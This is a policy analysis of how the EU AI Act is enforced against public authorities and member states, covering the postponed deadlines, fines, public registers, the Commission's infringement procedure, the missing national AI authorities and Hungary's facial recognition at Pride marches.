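Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020 and the Dutch national government opened one in 2022, all before the Act existed. No law required entries at the time, so a missing system was not evidence of a violation. Under Article 49, a public authority that fails to register a high-risk system breaks the law.

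### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the duties on high-risk systems would have begun.

| Duty | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
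| Authorities in place and their contact details public | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Articles 26 and 27, for new systems in areas such as policing, benefits and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' existing high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI components of the EU's own large databases, if in use before August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

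Public bodies can probably also wait until December 2027 to register under Article 49. That article is not among the postponed parts of the Act, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

Article 111 sets stricter rules for governments' existing systems than for companies'. A company can keep an old high-risk system indefinitely without complying, unless someone significantly changes its design. A system meant for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment kept that date but moved the cut-off for counting as an old system from August 2026 to December 2027. A welfare office that installs a fraud-detection system in November 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to assess its effect on people's rights, while an office that installs a new product in January 2028 has to do the assessment before using it.

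The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widens this gap by treating every unit of a system as old if its maker lawfully sold or supplied one unit before the cut-off. An office could probably buy another copy in 2029 and still wait until August 2030 to comply, if the design had not changed.

### Fines on public bodies

Article 99 sets maximum fines of €35 million for banned practices and €15 million for most other breaches, including breaches of the deployers' duties in Article 26. The limits can be higher for large companies because they rise with turnover. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 27, which requires a rights impact assessment, is not on the list of breaches that carry these fines. States can still punish a body that skips the assessment, because Article 99 tells them to set penalties for any infringement, but the Act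 does not fix an amount.

Article 99(8) requires each state to decide "to what extent" regulators may impose these fines on its public authorities, and the wording seems to allow a state to exempt them entirely. A police force that broke the ban on live face recognition could therefore owe millions in one state and nothing in another.

The Act itself makes the EU's own institutions liable to fines. Article 100 allows the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, to fine them up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for any other breach. That includes failing to carry out a rights impact assessment, so on this point the Act is tougher on an EU agency than on a national ministry. But the highest fine is less than a twentieth of the maximum for a company. Because the money goes into the EU's general budget, which funds most of the institutions,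 and the fine must not impair the institution's work, it probably hurts mainly through bad publicity.

States had to have their own penalty rules ready by 2 August 2025, yet Cullen International found in April 2026 that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law, with proposals in nine other countries. Ireland's draft scheme of February 2026 limited fines on public-sector bodies to €1 million, according to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, has since passed the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), and the fines a regulator can impose depend on its final text. The Act also provides for notices that prohibit a product. An order to stop using a system may worry a police force more than a fine that the treasury covers.

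The EU's 2016 data protection law also lets member states decide whether and how much to fine public authorities, and their choices suggest how they will handle such fines under AI law. Ireland capped the fines at €1 million, the same limit as in its draft AI legislation, while Germany's federal data protection act rules them out.

### Yes-or-no duties and standards of care

A government and its critics would agree on whether it has met a duty to publish an authority's contact details. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page lists each state's contact point, with an asterisk where the national decision is not final and a dash where the state gives no contact. Anyone can check the list, and a government cannot claim that the duty was unclearly worded. Chayes and Chayes consider unclear wording a common cause of breaches. But a state can satisfy such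 a duty just by naming an office. The page has listed Ireland's contact point as the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. An outsider can learn from this that Ireland has a contact point, but not whether it is independent of the government.

A standard of care addresses the problem of authorities that exist only in name. Article 70 of the EU AI Act also requires "adequate technical, financial and human resources", and an authority without engineers would fail that test. A standard suits the EU because no single staff number would fit every member state from Malta to Germany. But each state judges whether its own resources are adequate, and an enforcer who disagrees has to persuade a court.

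Lawmakers can also weaken a standard without deleting it. Article 4 used to require deployers, including public bodies, to ensure as best they could that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support its development and are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level, so one training session a year might now be enough.

A law can get some of the benefits of both a broad standard and a measurable requirement by combining them. It could keep the word "adequate" and also require each state to publish how many technical staff its authority employs, what it spends, and how many public bodies it inspected that year. Outsiders could compare those figures with the national budget and with figures from similar countries. A government could still hire unsuitable people, but the figures would show if it left the authority unstaffed.

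### A named official

If the law makes a named official responsible, a parliament, court or journalist has somebody to question when a public body breaks a rule. The AI Act does this only in part. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, and under Article 71 the database includes the names and contact details of the people who register a system and can legally represent the body. The Act does not require the body to name who decided to buy the system or who approved the impact assessment, and it attaches no personal consequence to either decision.

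Public bodies can defeat a duty to name a responsible official by naming someone junior, who then takes the blame for decisions made higher up. Officials also change jobs, so published names go out of date. Publishing the name of someone in the police may put that person at risk, so the law could have police forces publish the job title instead.

An outsider can check an entry in the public part of the database by looking up the person it names in the body's staff directory, to see whether they still work there and how senior they are. A better rule would require the head of the authority to sign the impact assessment, because a police chief, for example, can switch a system off and a data officer usually cannot.

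### A public register

People cannot complain about an AI system they have never heard of. If Simmons is right that governments comply mainly because of domestic pressure, a public register may do more for compliance than a fine. A register costs little, and journalists, courts and regulators can all use it. The AI Act strengthens it by making registration a condition of use.

The database's weakness is that it shows only what authorities have entered. To find omissions, readers have to compare it with records that governments publish for other reasons, such as tender notices, budgets and court judgments. Suppose a city has awarded a contract for software that ranks applicants for social housing, but the database has no entry for the city. Either the supplier has decided that the product is not high-risk, or someone has broken the law. The supplier's own entry should show which, because a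 supplier that relies on the exemption must also register.

This method fails for police and border systems, because the public cannot see their entries. The law could still require the Commission to publish how many entries each country's police and border authorities have made, which would reveal little about operations. The public could then ask why a large country had no entries. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these also have gaps.

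### A fixed deadline

If a duty has no deadline, a government can always claim to be still working on it. Of the 18 tasks that Zenner lists for setting up national supervision, 14 have no concrete time frame of their own and only three have a fixed completion date. A deadline makes lateness easy to prove. The German law that settles which authorities supervise AI, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026, 354 days after the deadline.

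A deadline can fail when the governments it binds are able to postpone it. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: the technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. The governments that had failed to set up those authorities also sit in the Council, which adopted the postponement with the Parliament. This gave their own police forces and welfare offices 16 more months to comply. The late standards were a real obstacle, and nobody has shown that governments delayed on purpose, but they still have an incentive to delay. A law could reduce that incentive by starting public bodies' duties on a fixed date, whether or not the state has named a supervisor.

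Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring old systems into line with the Act, which sets no intermediate steps. In 2028, an outsider will have no official list of those systems and no way to tell whether a police force is on schedule. An early duty to list the systems, even without assessing them, would give everyone a baseline for measuring progress.

### A default when the state does nothing

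Most duties in the Act require a government to act, so it loses little by delaying. Under the rule on live face recognition, however, police may not use the technology unless the state passes a law allowing it. The government must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days and face public debate while passing it. Outsiders can check this by searching the national statute book, because any live use by police in a country without such a law is unlawful.

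If a state does not name a regulator under the EU AI Act, nobody inspects its public bodies. The Act could have let an EU body supervise them until the state named one. That would have removed the incentive to delay, though governments would probably have opposed it as an intrusion on their powers.

Some laws treat official silence as approval. According to KI-Verband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a paper from the German AI industry association, the German draft law gives a developer permission to test a high-risk system if the authority does not respond to the test plan within 30 days. Similarly, Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national authority allow a system into use before the usual checks for exceptional reasons such as public security, and its decision counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another state objects within 15 days. Such clauses protect applicants from slow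 officials, but they also let a government loosen the rules simply by understaffing the office that applies them.

Strict defaults can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, as when a hospital's patients lose the benefit of diagnostic software because a ministry missed a filing date. They therefore suit powers that the public can do without for a while, such as live face recognition, better than services that people depend on every day. They also have to be enforced, and a ban on live face recognition binds a police force only if a judge, a regulator or a defence lawyer finds out that the force used it.

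## Opening a case against a member state

Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission can take a government that breaks EU law to the Court of Justice, but it has to write to the government twice first. The Commission has no deadline for any of these steps, and it never has to sue. Most cases end long before a hearing, so the procedure is mostly a negotiation in which the threat of a court case grows with each letter.

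### Talks before a case

Anyone may complain to the Commission about a breach of EU law, but a complainant can't force it to open a case. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, investigates poor administration in EU bodies. On 3 December 2026 she opened an inquiry into how the Commission handles these complaints, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026).

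If a dispute looks easy to settle, European Commission officials first hold a "pre-infringement dialogue" with their national counterparts. In its April 2026 policy paper, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, the Commission promises more of these talks where a quick solution is realistic. For serious breaches with good evidence, it intends to skip the talks and open a formal case immediately.

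The Commission started 332 dialogues between August 2025 and July 2026 and reported a 74% resolution rate. These figures come from its 2026 overview report, as described in The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). If the rate covers all 332 dialogues, about 246 disputes were settled, but it may cover only some of them. In its overview report for 2025, the Commission counted 168 dialogues started in seven months and reported solutions in two-thirds of the dialogues it had closed. A rate calculated that way excludes ongoing dialogues, which probably involve harder disputes.

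### The letter of formal notice

The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, normally decide on each formal step together, and they announce their decisions in batches. On 19 November 2026, for example, they opened a series of new cases and closed 55 old ones, as EUbusiness's *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reported.

A case starts with a letter of formal notice, in which the Commission sets out the suspected breach and asks the government to reply within two months. Governments have often asked for longer, but in April 2026 the Commission announced that it would extend this deadline only in very exceptional circumstances, such as unforeseeable events.

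According to the European Commission, two-thirds of all cases end at this stage. The letter is not necessarily the reason, since it carries no penalty and some governments would have complied without it. For example, a ministry that was already drafting the missing law can finish it, notify the Commission and see the case closed.

### The reasoned opinion

If the reply doesn't satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which gives the full legal argument against the state and a final deadline to comply, usually two months again. The Court judges whether the state was in breach when that deadline expired, so a government that names its AI authority a week late can still lose the case.

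The Commission will still grant extra time at this stage, but only if the government admits the breach and offers a realistic timetable for ending it. The government can ask only once, before the deadline expires, and for no more than three months. Requiring an admission gives a government that cannot comply quickly a reason to stop disputing the breach.

In April 2026 the Commission also promised faster action when a state has notified no law at all to transpose a directive. The state should normally receive a reasoned opinion within six months of the first letter. The promise covers only directives, so it does not apply to a case about a missing AI authority under the AI Act, which is a regulation.

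Most of the infringement cases the Commission opened in 2025 were about late transposition. It opened 552 in total (Bonini 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*), and 370 of them concerned 36 directives that states had not transposed in time. That left about 180 cases for every other kind of breach, or fewer than seven per member state. A case about how a police force uses AI would have to compete with these for the Commission's attention.

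### Referral, judgment and second case

The commissioners also decide whether to refer a case to the Court. The Commission says about 95% of cases end before referral. So out of every 100 cases, roughly 67 end after the letter of formal notice, 28 end at a later stage before referral, and 5 go to Court.

The last figure is probably too low. The 71 referrals that Bonini reports for 2025 equal 13% of the cases opened that year. Most referrals come from cases opened earlier, so the two figures need not match, but the gap is large and the Commission does not give the period that its 95% covers. Börzel's data also suggest a higher figure. She found that about 30% of cases with a reasoned opinion went on to the Court. If a third of all cases reach a reasoned opinion, about 10 of every 100 would go to the Court.

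The Court has no fixed time limit. If it rules against a state, it declares the breach, and the state must end that breach. The judgment does not shut down a system or appoint a regulator. If the state still does nothing, the Commission writes to it again and can then bring a second case, in which the Court can impose a lump sum, a penalty payment or both.

The Court can fine a state in a first case only if the state has failed to notify the laws that transpose a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so this rule does not cover it. A state without an AI authority could therefore lose in Court and owe nothing. It could be fined only if it ignored the judgment and lost a second case, and Börzel counted fewer than a hundred second cases in about forty years.

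### How long a case takes

The cases the Commission closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded in a 2024 special report that the Commission handled infringement cases better than before but still took too long to close them.

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the Commission opened 874 cases and closed 499, according to The Brussels Times, and it now has close to 2,000 open. If it kept closing cases at that rate and opened no new ones, it would need about four years to clear the backlog.

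If the published totals all count cases in the same way, the Commission opened almost twice as many cases in the first seven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. It opened 373 in the first seven months of 2025 and 552 in the whole year, so it opened 179 from August to December. Subtracting those from the 874 opened from August 2025 to July 2026 leaves 695 for the first seven months of 2026. Unless the Commission also closes more cases, the average case will take longer.

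Some of the delay is deliberate. The political scientist Sivaram Cheruvu found that the Commission, which chooses the date of every step, delays cases until it expects a friendlier government in the country concerned. Waiting can bring compliance sooner than suing, because a hostile government may turn a court case into a campaign issue and its successor may settle within weeks.

Any harm from delaying a case falls on the people the rule protects. Waiting until after an election does little harm if a country is a few months late in naming an AI authority. But if its police are scanning crowds with banned cameras, the delay leaves people under surveillance until the vote, and a government more willing to comply may not win.

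Cheruvu's finding also affects how to read the closure figures. A case that takes three years will often outlast the government that caused it. If a new government then complies, the case counts as a success, although the voters may have done more than the Commission to bring about compliance.

### The missing AI authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act is a good test of the procedure because a breach is easy to prove. States had to name their authorities and notify the European Commission by 2 August 2025. The Commission warned on its page of national contact points that it might open a formal infringement procedure against any state that failed to do so.

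*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, counted eight of a possible 27 contact points on that page in March 2026. In June the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, counted nine states with both kinds of authority.

The step from eight to nine is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two lists measure different things and have only five states in common: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. In April 2026 the Commission's page listed no contact point for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, all of which the institute counts as complete. Denmark's law had taken effect on the day of the deadline. The Commission listed Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which the institute counts as only partly done. For Latvia, the institute had found only a ministry report suggesting which bodies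 should do the work.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that a state can name an authority without notifying the Commission, and vice versa. The Commission plans a single online tool for governments to notify it of such appointments under EU regulations. The tool could let it spot a missing AI authority as easily as it now spots a missing transposition law.

The institute's June table is the latest full count. Germany's law of 22 July should raise the number of states that have named both kinds of authority to ten. Poland's lower house had passed its bill on 11 June, but the upper house still had to vote. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither kind by June, though Greece expected a draft law that month.

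All 27 states have met a related duty in the same Act, to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and may ask to see documents on high-risk AI systems. These bodies already existed, so a ministry only had to name them. Austria listed 19 and Hungary one. Naming a market surveillance authority is harder because it usually takes a national law, a budget and an agreement between ministries that may all want the job or all want to avoid it. The contrast fits the management view better than the enforcement view, because governments did the easy task promptly and the hard one late. It also fits a simpler explanation, that governments give up nothing by listing existing bodies.

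When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it already listed slow progress in naming authorities among the obstacles to applying the Act. Its draft allowed more time for the high-risk rules but not for naming authorities.

In its February 2026 comments on the draft amendment, Germany suggested either a later deadline for setting up national supervision or a standstill period before the Commission could start infringement proceedings (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). Ireland, which had already named its own authorities, asked the other governments to consider the idea further. The German cabinet had approved its own bill only that month, so Germany would have been one of the main beneficiaries of the extra time.

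A standstill would spare a ministry from drafting replies to Brussels while it steers a bill through parliament, and would save the Commission the effort of a case that would soon end anyway. But the procedure already gives a state two months to answer the first letter, and usually far longer before any more serious step. With a written guarantee, governments that have not begun drafting a bill would also know that they could safely wait.

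The July amendment left the deadline at 2 August 2025, but Germany seems to have had its standstill in practice. No infringement case over a missing AI authority had become public by early December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The Commission announces its decisions in large batches, so a letter may have gone unnoticed, and informal talks would probably not be public.

The Commission's account of its own work shows no sign of a case either. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, reports each year on how she has enforced the EU's digital laws. The European Commission's summary of her latest report, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, covers the twelve months to July 2026. Its only example of action against member states concerns cybersecurity law. On the AI Act, it mentions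 a service desk that helps public authorities and others understand the rules.

The number of late states does not explain the lack of cases. In September 2026 the Commission wrote to 18 countries at once for not fully transposing new electricity market rules, The Brussels Times reported. The same number of states had not finished naming their AI authorities in June. However, the electricity rules were in a directive, and the Commission routinely checks whether states have notified it of the measures they took to transpose directives.

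### Two other laws with missing authorities

The Commission has acted against states that failed to name authorities under other regulations, at very different speeds. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required each state to appoint and empower a national coordinator by 17 February 2024. That December, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on several Member States to designate national DSA coordinators* (2024), the Commission opened a case against Bulgaria with a letter of formal notice and sent reasoned opinions to Belgium, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. In May 2025 it referred five states to the Court, including Spain and Poland.

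The EU's Deforestation Regulation requires national authorities to check that goods such as rubber do not come from recently cleared forest. States had to name these authorities by 30 December 2023. EUbusiness reported that the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland on 19 November 2026.

| Law | Deadline for naming authorities | Step taken | Time since deadline |
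|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | Reasoned opinions to four states, December 2024 | 10 months |
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | Referral of five states to the Court, May 2025 | 15 months |
| Deforestation Regulation | 30 December 2023 | Letters of formal notice to four states, November 2026 | Almost 35 months |
| AI Act | 2 August 2025 | No known case by early December 2026 | 16 months |

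The Commission would have taken the slowest states to court over their AI authorities in November 2026 if it had moved as fast as it did in the Digital Services Act cases. If it moves at the pace of the deforestation cases instead, it will send its first letters in about June 2028. The rules for high-risk systems in policing, benefits and education will have applied for six months by then, and some countries will have had nobody to enforce them.

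The Commission may have moved at different speeds because it needed some authorities more urgently than others. The Digital Services Act applied in full from the day the coordinators were due, so a missing coordinator immediately left users without a regulator. Lawmakers twice postponed the duties of the companies that authorities were supposed to check under the Deforestation Regulation. The AI Act falls between the two. Its high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, but its bans have applied since February 2025 and its transparency rules since August 2026. A country without a market surveillance authority has nobody to fine companies that break the rules already in force.

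Both sets of cases show that the Commission may act against a state even after it has named an authority. Bulgaria had named authorities for every product in the Deforestation Regulation except rubber, and still received a letter. By December 2024 it had also chosen a body to supervise online platforms, but it received a letter about platform supervision too. So the Commission could pursue a state that has named a market surveillance authority for AI but nobody to oversee the certifiers, or one that has named both without giving them powers.

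Bulgaria and Poland were both targets of cases over online platforms and deforestation, and neither had finished naming its AI authorities in June 2026. This suggests that they have trouble setting up new authorities in general, not that they object to regulating AI. If so, finding out why their appointments stall will probably help more than sending another letter.

### What the 74% rate would predict

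Suppose the Commission opened a dialogue with each of the 18 states that had not finished by June 2026, and that these talks went as well as the average dialogue:

18 × 0.74 ≈ 13

Thirteen states would settle in talks and five would go on to a formal case. If two-thirds of those five then complied after the letter of formal notice, one or two would receive a reasoned opinion. At a referral rate of 5%, the expected number of states taken to Court would be about 0.2, so probably none would be.

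The Digital Services Act shows how far off this could be. Even if all 27 states had been late in appointing their coordinators, a 5% referral rate would have produced one or perhaps two Court cases, but the Commission brought five. Cases about missing authorities seem more likely than average to reach Court, possibly because the breach is so easy to prove that the Commission risks little by suing.

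The 74% comes from disputes that the Commission chose to handle through talks because it thought they could end quickly. Applying it to all 18 states assumes that each is as close to a solution as those disputes were. But in June, only twelve had a bill, a proposal or one authority in place, while the other six had neither kind of authority.

Dialogues could also look successful without having any effect. If the twelve states finished what they had begun and the other six did nothing, the resolution rate would be 67%, close to the Commission's average. Germany passed its law without any known case against it. To show that dialogues work, the Commission would have to compare these states with similar ones that it left alone, or at least show that governments moved faster after the dialogues began.

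The calculation also leaves out time. A state that settles after two years of talks counts as resolved, just like one that settles in two months. For a duty that was already ten months overdue in June 2026, when a state complies matters nearly as much as whether it does.

A dispute over a missing authority can end as soon as the government names one, even if that authority has no engineers. The Commission would then have to open a new dispute about the authority's resources.

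## When the enforcer holds back

The European Commission had the power to open cases over the missing AI authorities, but as far as is publicly known it opened none. Political scientists use the term forbearance for an enforcer's deliberate choice not to use its powers. The term comes from Alisha Holland, who used it to explain why elected politicians leave laws unenforced when enforcement would lose them votes. It does not apply to an enforcer that lacks the staff to act. It also does not apply to one that could never change its mind, because that enforcer has nothing to offer by holding back.

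The Commission has a reason to avoid taking governments to court that an ordinary prosecutor does not, because it needs those governments to adopt its proposed laws in the Council. A government that resents a court case can make a proposal harder to pass. From November 2025 to July 2026, the Commission was seeking the Council's approval for the Digital Omnibus while most of the governments there were late in setting up their AI authorities. Nobody has shown that it kept quiet to win their votes.

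### The fall in cases after 2004

Between 1978 and 2004, the number of cases the Commission opened each year rose from 95 to 1,952, and the number it referred to the Court of Justice rose from 15 to 259. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone*, calculate that new cases then fell by 67% and referrals by 87% between 2004 and 2018, although ten countries had joined the EU in 2004 and three more followed. The fall affected almost every member state and 27 of 30 policy areas.

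To find out why, Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people in late 2020 and 2021. Seventeen had worked at the Commission, and the others came from the European Parliament, the Court and campaign groups. Their account is mostly about José Manuel Barroso, a former prime minister of Portugal who became Commission president in November 2004. More than half a dozen officials recalled that heads of government berated him at summits about cases against their countries. He often knew nothing about these cases, because lawyers and departmental officials decided them and the commissioners usually approved them without discussion. One official said he began wheeling bags full of briefings into the meetings.

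Barroso and Catherine Day, who became the Commission's most senior civil servant in 2005, brought the process under political control. They stopped new cases in the month before each summit. Their largest reform was EU Pilot, a confidential exchange with the government that had to come before any formal letter. The exchange was not required when a state had only failed to notify the Commission that it had put a directive into national law. Complainants had no part in the exchange. EU Pilot let officials close a file without the agreement of the Commission's Legal Service, which the old rules had required, but they needed a commissioner's approval to open one.

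Fifteen governments joined EU Pilot at first, and all 27 had joined by 2012. When asked why governments liked it, a former official laughed and said, "Well, of course they are supportive, because they get off the hook!" Officials saw little point in spending months on a case their superiors would probably drop.

The next president, Jean-Claude Juncker, found that the system also blocked cases he wanted to bring, and his staff valued the threat of a lawsuit as leverage. His Commission made EU Pilot optional, although national ambassadors protested. One official recalled that even the Dutch, who usually call for stricter enforcement, wanted to keep EU Pilot because their prime minister disliked reading in the newspapers that he had broken EU law. The number of cases that the Commission opens at its own discretion only partly recovered.

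The interviews supply a motive, which the statistics cannot. But Kelemen and Pavone chose interviewees for their inside knowledge, and several were lawyers who had lost influence through the reforms. The harshest claims, that the hidden aim was to kill off cases and that governments lied in their replies, come from a single former official. It is more persuasive that people who approved of the reforms describe the same motive. One said the Commission had rebuilt its relations with governments and was not trying to achieve high case numbers in Court.

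The decline began earlier than the interviews suggest. Börzel's adjusted rate of reasoned opinions peaked in 1994, ten years before Barroso took office. His presidency can therefore explain the sharp fall in the number of cases, but probably not the whole decline.

### Other explanations

Governments may have begun to obey EU law more. Börzel's data partly support this, since most countries that joined from 2004 onwards have better compliance records than older members. Kelemen and Pavone reply that complaints to the Commission reached record levels after 2004 and that national courts sent the Court of Justice more questions about EU law. They add that the EU's output of new laws had been shrinking since the late 1980s, too slowly to explain a sudden drop.

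However, complaints are weak evidence of law-breaking. According to figures in *A causal loop* (Falkner 2018), the Commission closed 3,026 complaints in 2016 and found no breach of EU law in 2,253 of them. But the Commission, whose restraint is in question, made those findings itself.

Earlier dialogue may have settled disputes that would once have become cases. In 2016 the Commission closed 875 EU Pilot files and accepted the government's answer in 630 of them, or 72%. Kelemen and Pavone agree that some of these disputes were misunderstandings, but they doubt that dialogue explains most of the fall in cases, because the number of discretionary cases stayed low after EU Pilot became optional. They also find no sign that the Commission was saving its effort for important or promising cases. After 2004 the Court did not assign the Commission's cases to larger panels of judges, as it does with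 important ones, and the Commission kept winning about 90% of them.

Falkner counts 212 new infringement cases at the Court in 2007 and 31 in 2016. She suggests that the Commission sues less because it has come to doubt that a judgment can stop a government determined to carry on. Each judgment that a state ignores makes the next one less of a threat, so a prudent enforcer sues sparingly. At the end of 2016, 95 cases were still open after the Court had ruled against the state, and 10 were still open after it had ruled twice.

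By Falkner's figures, the Court found against states 924 times from 2005 to 2016. Even if all 95 open cases came from those years, about nine in ten of the cases had ended. Resistance after a judgment is rare, though it may be concentrated in the disputes that matter most to governments. Falkner presents the link between ignored judgments and fewer lawsuits as speculation.

Governments also resist enforcement by intervening in cases before the Court. In *Authority transfer and governmental legal contestation before the court of justice*, Deters and Bornemann (2025) examined 2,395 enforcement cases that the Court decided between 1954 and 2022. When other governments took sides, they strongly tended to support the accused state. For example, when the Commission sued the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland for refusing to take in relocated refugees, the three defended each other. Deters and Bornemann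 conclude that this growing opposition led the Commission to hold back. But in 88% of the cases no other government intervened, so complaints at summits probably mattered more than briefs in court.

Waters (2023), in *Supplying Infringements*, proposes that the Commission held back because commissioners were busy with crises such as the euro, migration and Brexit. To estimate how much of each meeting went on crises, Waters applied a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to the minutes of 671 weekly Commission meetings from 2005 to 2020. In years when crises took up more of the agenda, the Commission took fewer steps against states, from first letters to referrals. Covid-19 was the main exception. In the combined model, a year spent entirely on crises would have 67% fewer cases than a year without any. A more realistic rise of ten percentage points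 in the share of time spent on crises corresponds to about 10% fewer cases.

The crisis measure is the same for every country in a given year, so the study's 436 country-years contain only sixteen different values. Crises also became more frequent in the same years that cases were falling for other reasons. In the published version, *The EU Commission* (2023), Waters adds that the Commission pursues fewer cases as public hostility to the EU grows, partly because a state's refusal to comply damages the Commission's reputation. This is close to Kelemen and Pavone's argument.

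These explanations can all be partly true, but some fit the missing AI authorities better than others. Doubt that governments would obey a judgment does not explain the silence, because a government can end this breach with a single law and has little reason to defy the Court over it. A crowded agenda, a wish for the Council's goodwill and confidence that the laws are coming all remain possible explanations.

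### Does the rise since 2025 change the picture?

The Commission opened 874 cases between August 2025 and July 2026. Enforcement appears to be recovering after years of decline, but the number of new cases is still well below earlier levels.

| Period | Cases opened | Cases opened per member state | Referrals to the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 95 | 11 | 15 |
| 2004 | 1,952 | 78 | 259 |
| 2016 | 986 | 35 | 34 |
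| 2018 | 643 | 23 | – |
| 2025 | 552 | 20 | 71 |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | 874 | 32 | – |

The latest figure puts the Commission roughly back where it was in 2016, when researchers were already puzzled by its restraint. Referrals have doubled since then but are still little more than a quarter of the 2004 number.

Two-thirds of the cases opened in 2025 were about late transposition, which the Commission pursues almost automatically and which EU Pilot never covered. If the newer cases have the same mix, fewer than 300 of the 874 involved a decision to investigate what a government was actually doing. The rise in cases is therefore only weak evidence against Kelemen and Pavone. The Commission has also revived preliminary talks with governments. It is unclear whether the Commission will open an AI case that a government will fight, and Hungary gave it an opportunity to do so.

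### Facial recognition at banned Pride marches

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's first bans took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that outlawed Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify participants. The law passed in one day, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Until then, police could use the technology for infractions, which are offences too minor to count as crimes, only if the penalty could include custody. The new rules covered every infraction, including jaywalking. People who organised or attended a banned march faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500, according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*.

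The ban on marches built on a 2021 "child protection" law that restricted what minors could see or read about gay and transgender people. CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly* explains that the 2025 law prohibited assemblies that violated those restrictions, and that parliament amended the constitution to support the ban.

Whether the police powers broke the AI Act depends on when the software compares the faces. If cameras check marchers against a database as they walk past, Article 5 applies, and it clearly does not allow live identification for fining someone who joins a parade. If the police film the march and search the footage days later, Article 5 does not apply. Article 26 will forbid untargeted searches of recorded footage with no link to a criminal offence, and an infraction is arguably not a criminal offence. But those rules had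 not taken effect in 2025 and still have not.

A Commission spokesperson said the legality of Hungary's plans would depend on whether police used real-time or retrospective software, and that the Commission would examine the plans, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, thought Hungary's law appeared to allow live use. He told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be the "first big test" and that the surveillance would also breach the EU's data protection law. Laura Caroli, who worked for him on the negotiations, took the same view of Article 5 in heise online's *Pride parades*.

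Campaigners argued that the distinction did not exempt Hungary from the ban. In *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and two partner groups pointed out that police could film people, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. The Act also counts identification after a short delay as live use, so police cannot avoid the ban just by waiting a few minutes. But only the police know how long they wait, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

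The Commission could have challenged the text of the law without waiting for proof that the police had used live identification. A state may authorise live identification only within the limits of Article 5, so a law that allows it for jaywalking is unlawful even if the police never use it. Hungary's best reply would have been that its law did not mention live scanning and covered only recorded footage. The Commission would then have needed evidence of what the police did in practice, but the campaigners' appeals relied on what the law permitted, not on a documented scan of a crowd.

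Two days before Budapest Pride in June 2025, EFF, an American digital rights group, joined nearly 50 organisations in asking Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and three commissioners to act. The city council got around the ban by holding the march as a municipal cultural event, and more than 100,000 people came. The march in the town of Pécs on 4 October did not have that protection. Police banned it, Hungary's highest court upheld the ban, and people marched anyway. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) shows campaigners still asking for an infringement case in mid-October, seven months after the vote. They also wanted the Commission to ask the Court for interim measures, which would have suspended the law until judgment. The Court can order these only once someone has brought a case.

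The Commission had by then been suing Hungary for three years over the older child protection law. The Court ruled on 21 April 2026 that the law breached EU law on several grounds, including Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values, such as equality and respect for human rights. According to Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*, the Court had never before found a breach of that article in a case against a member state.

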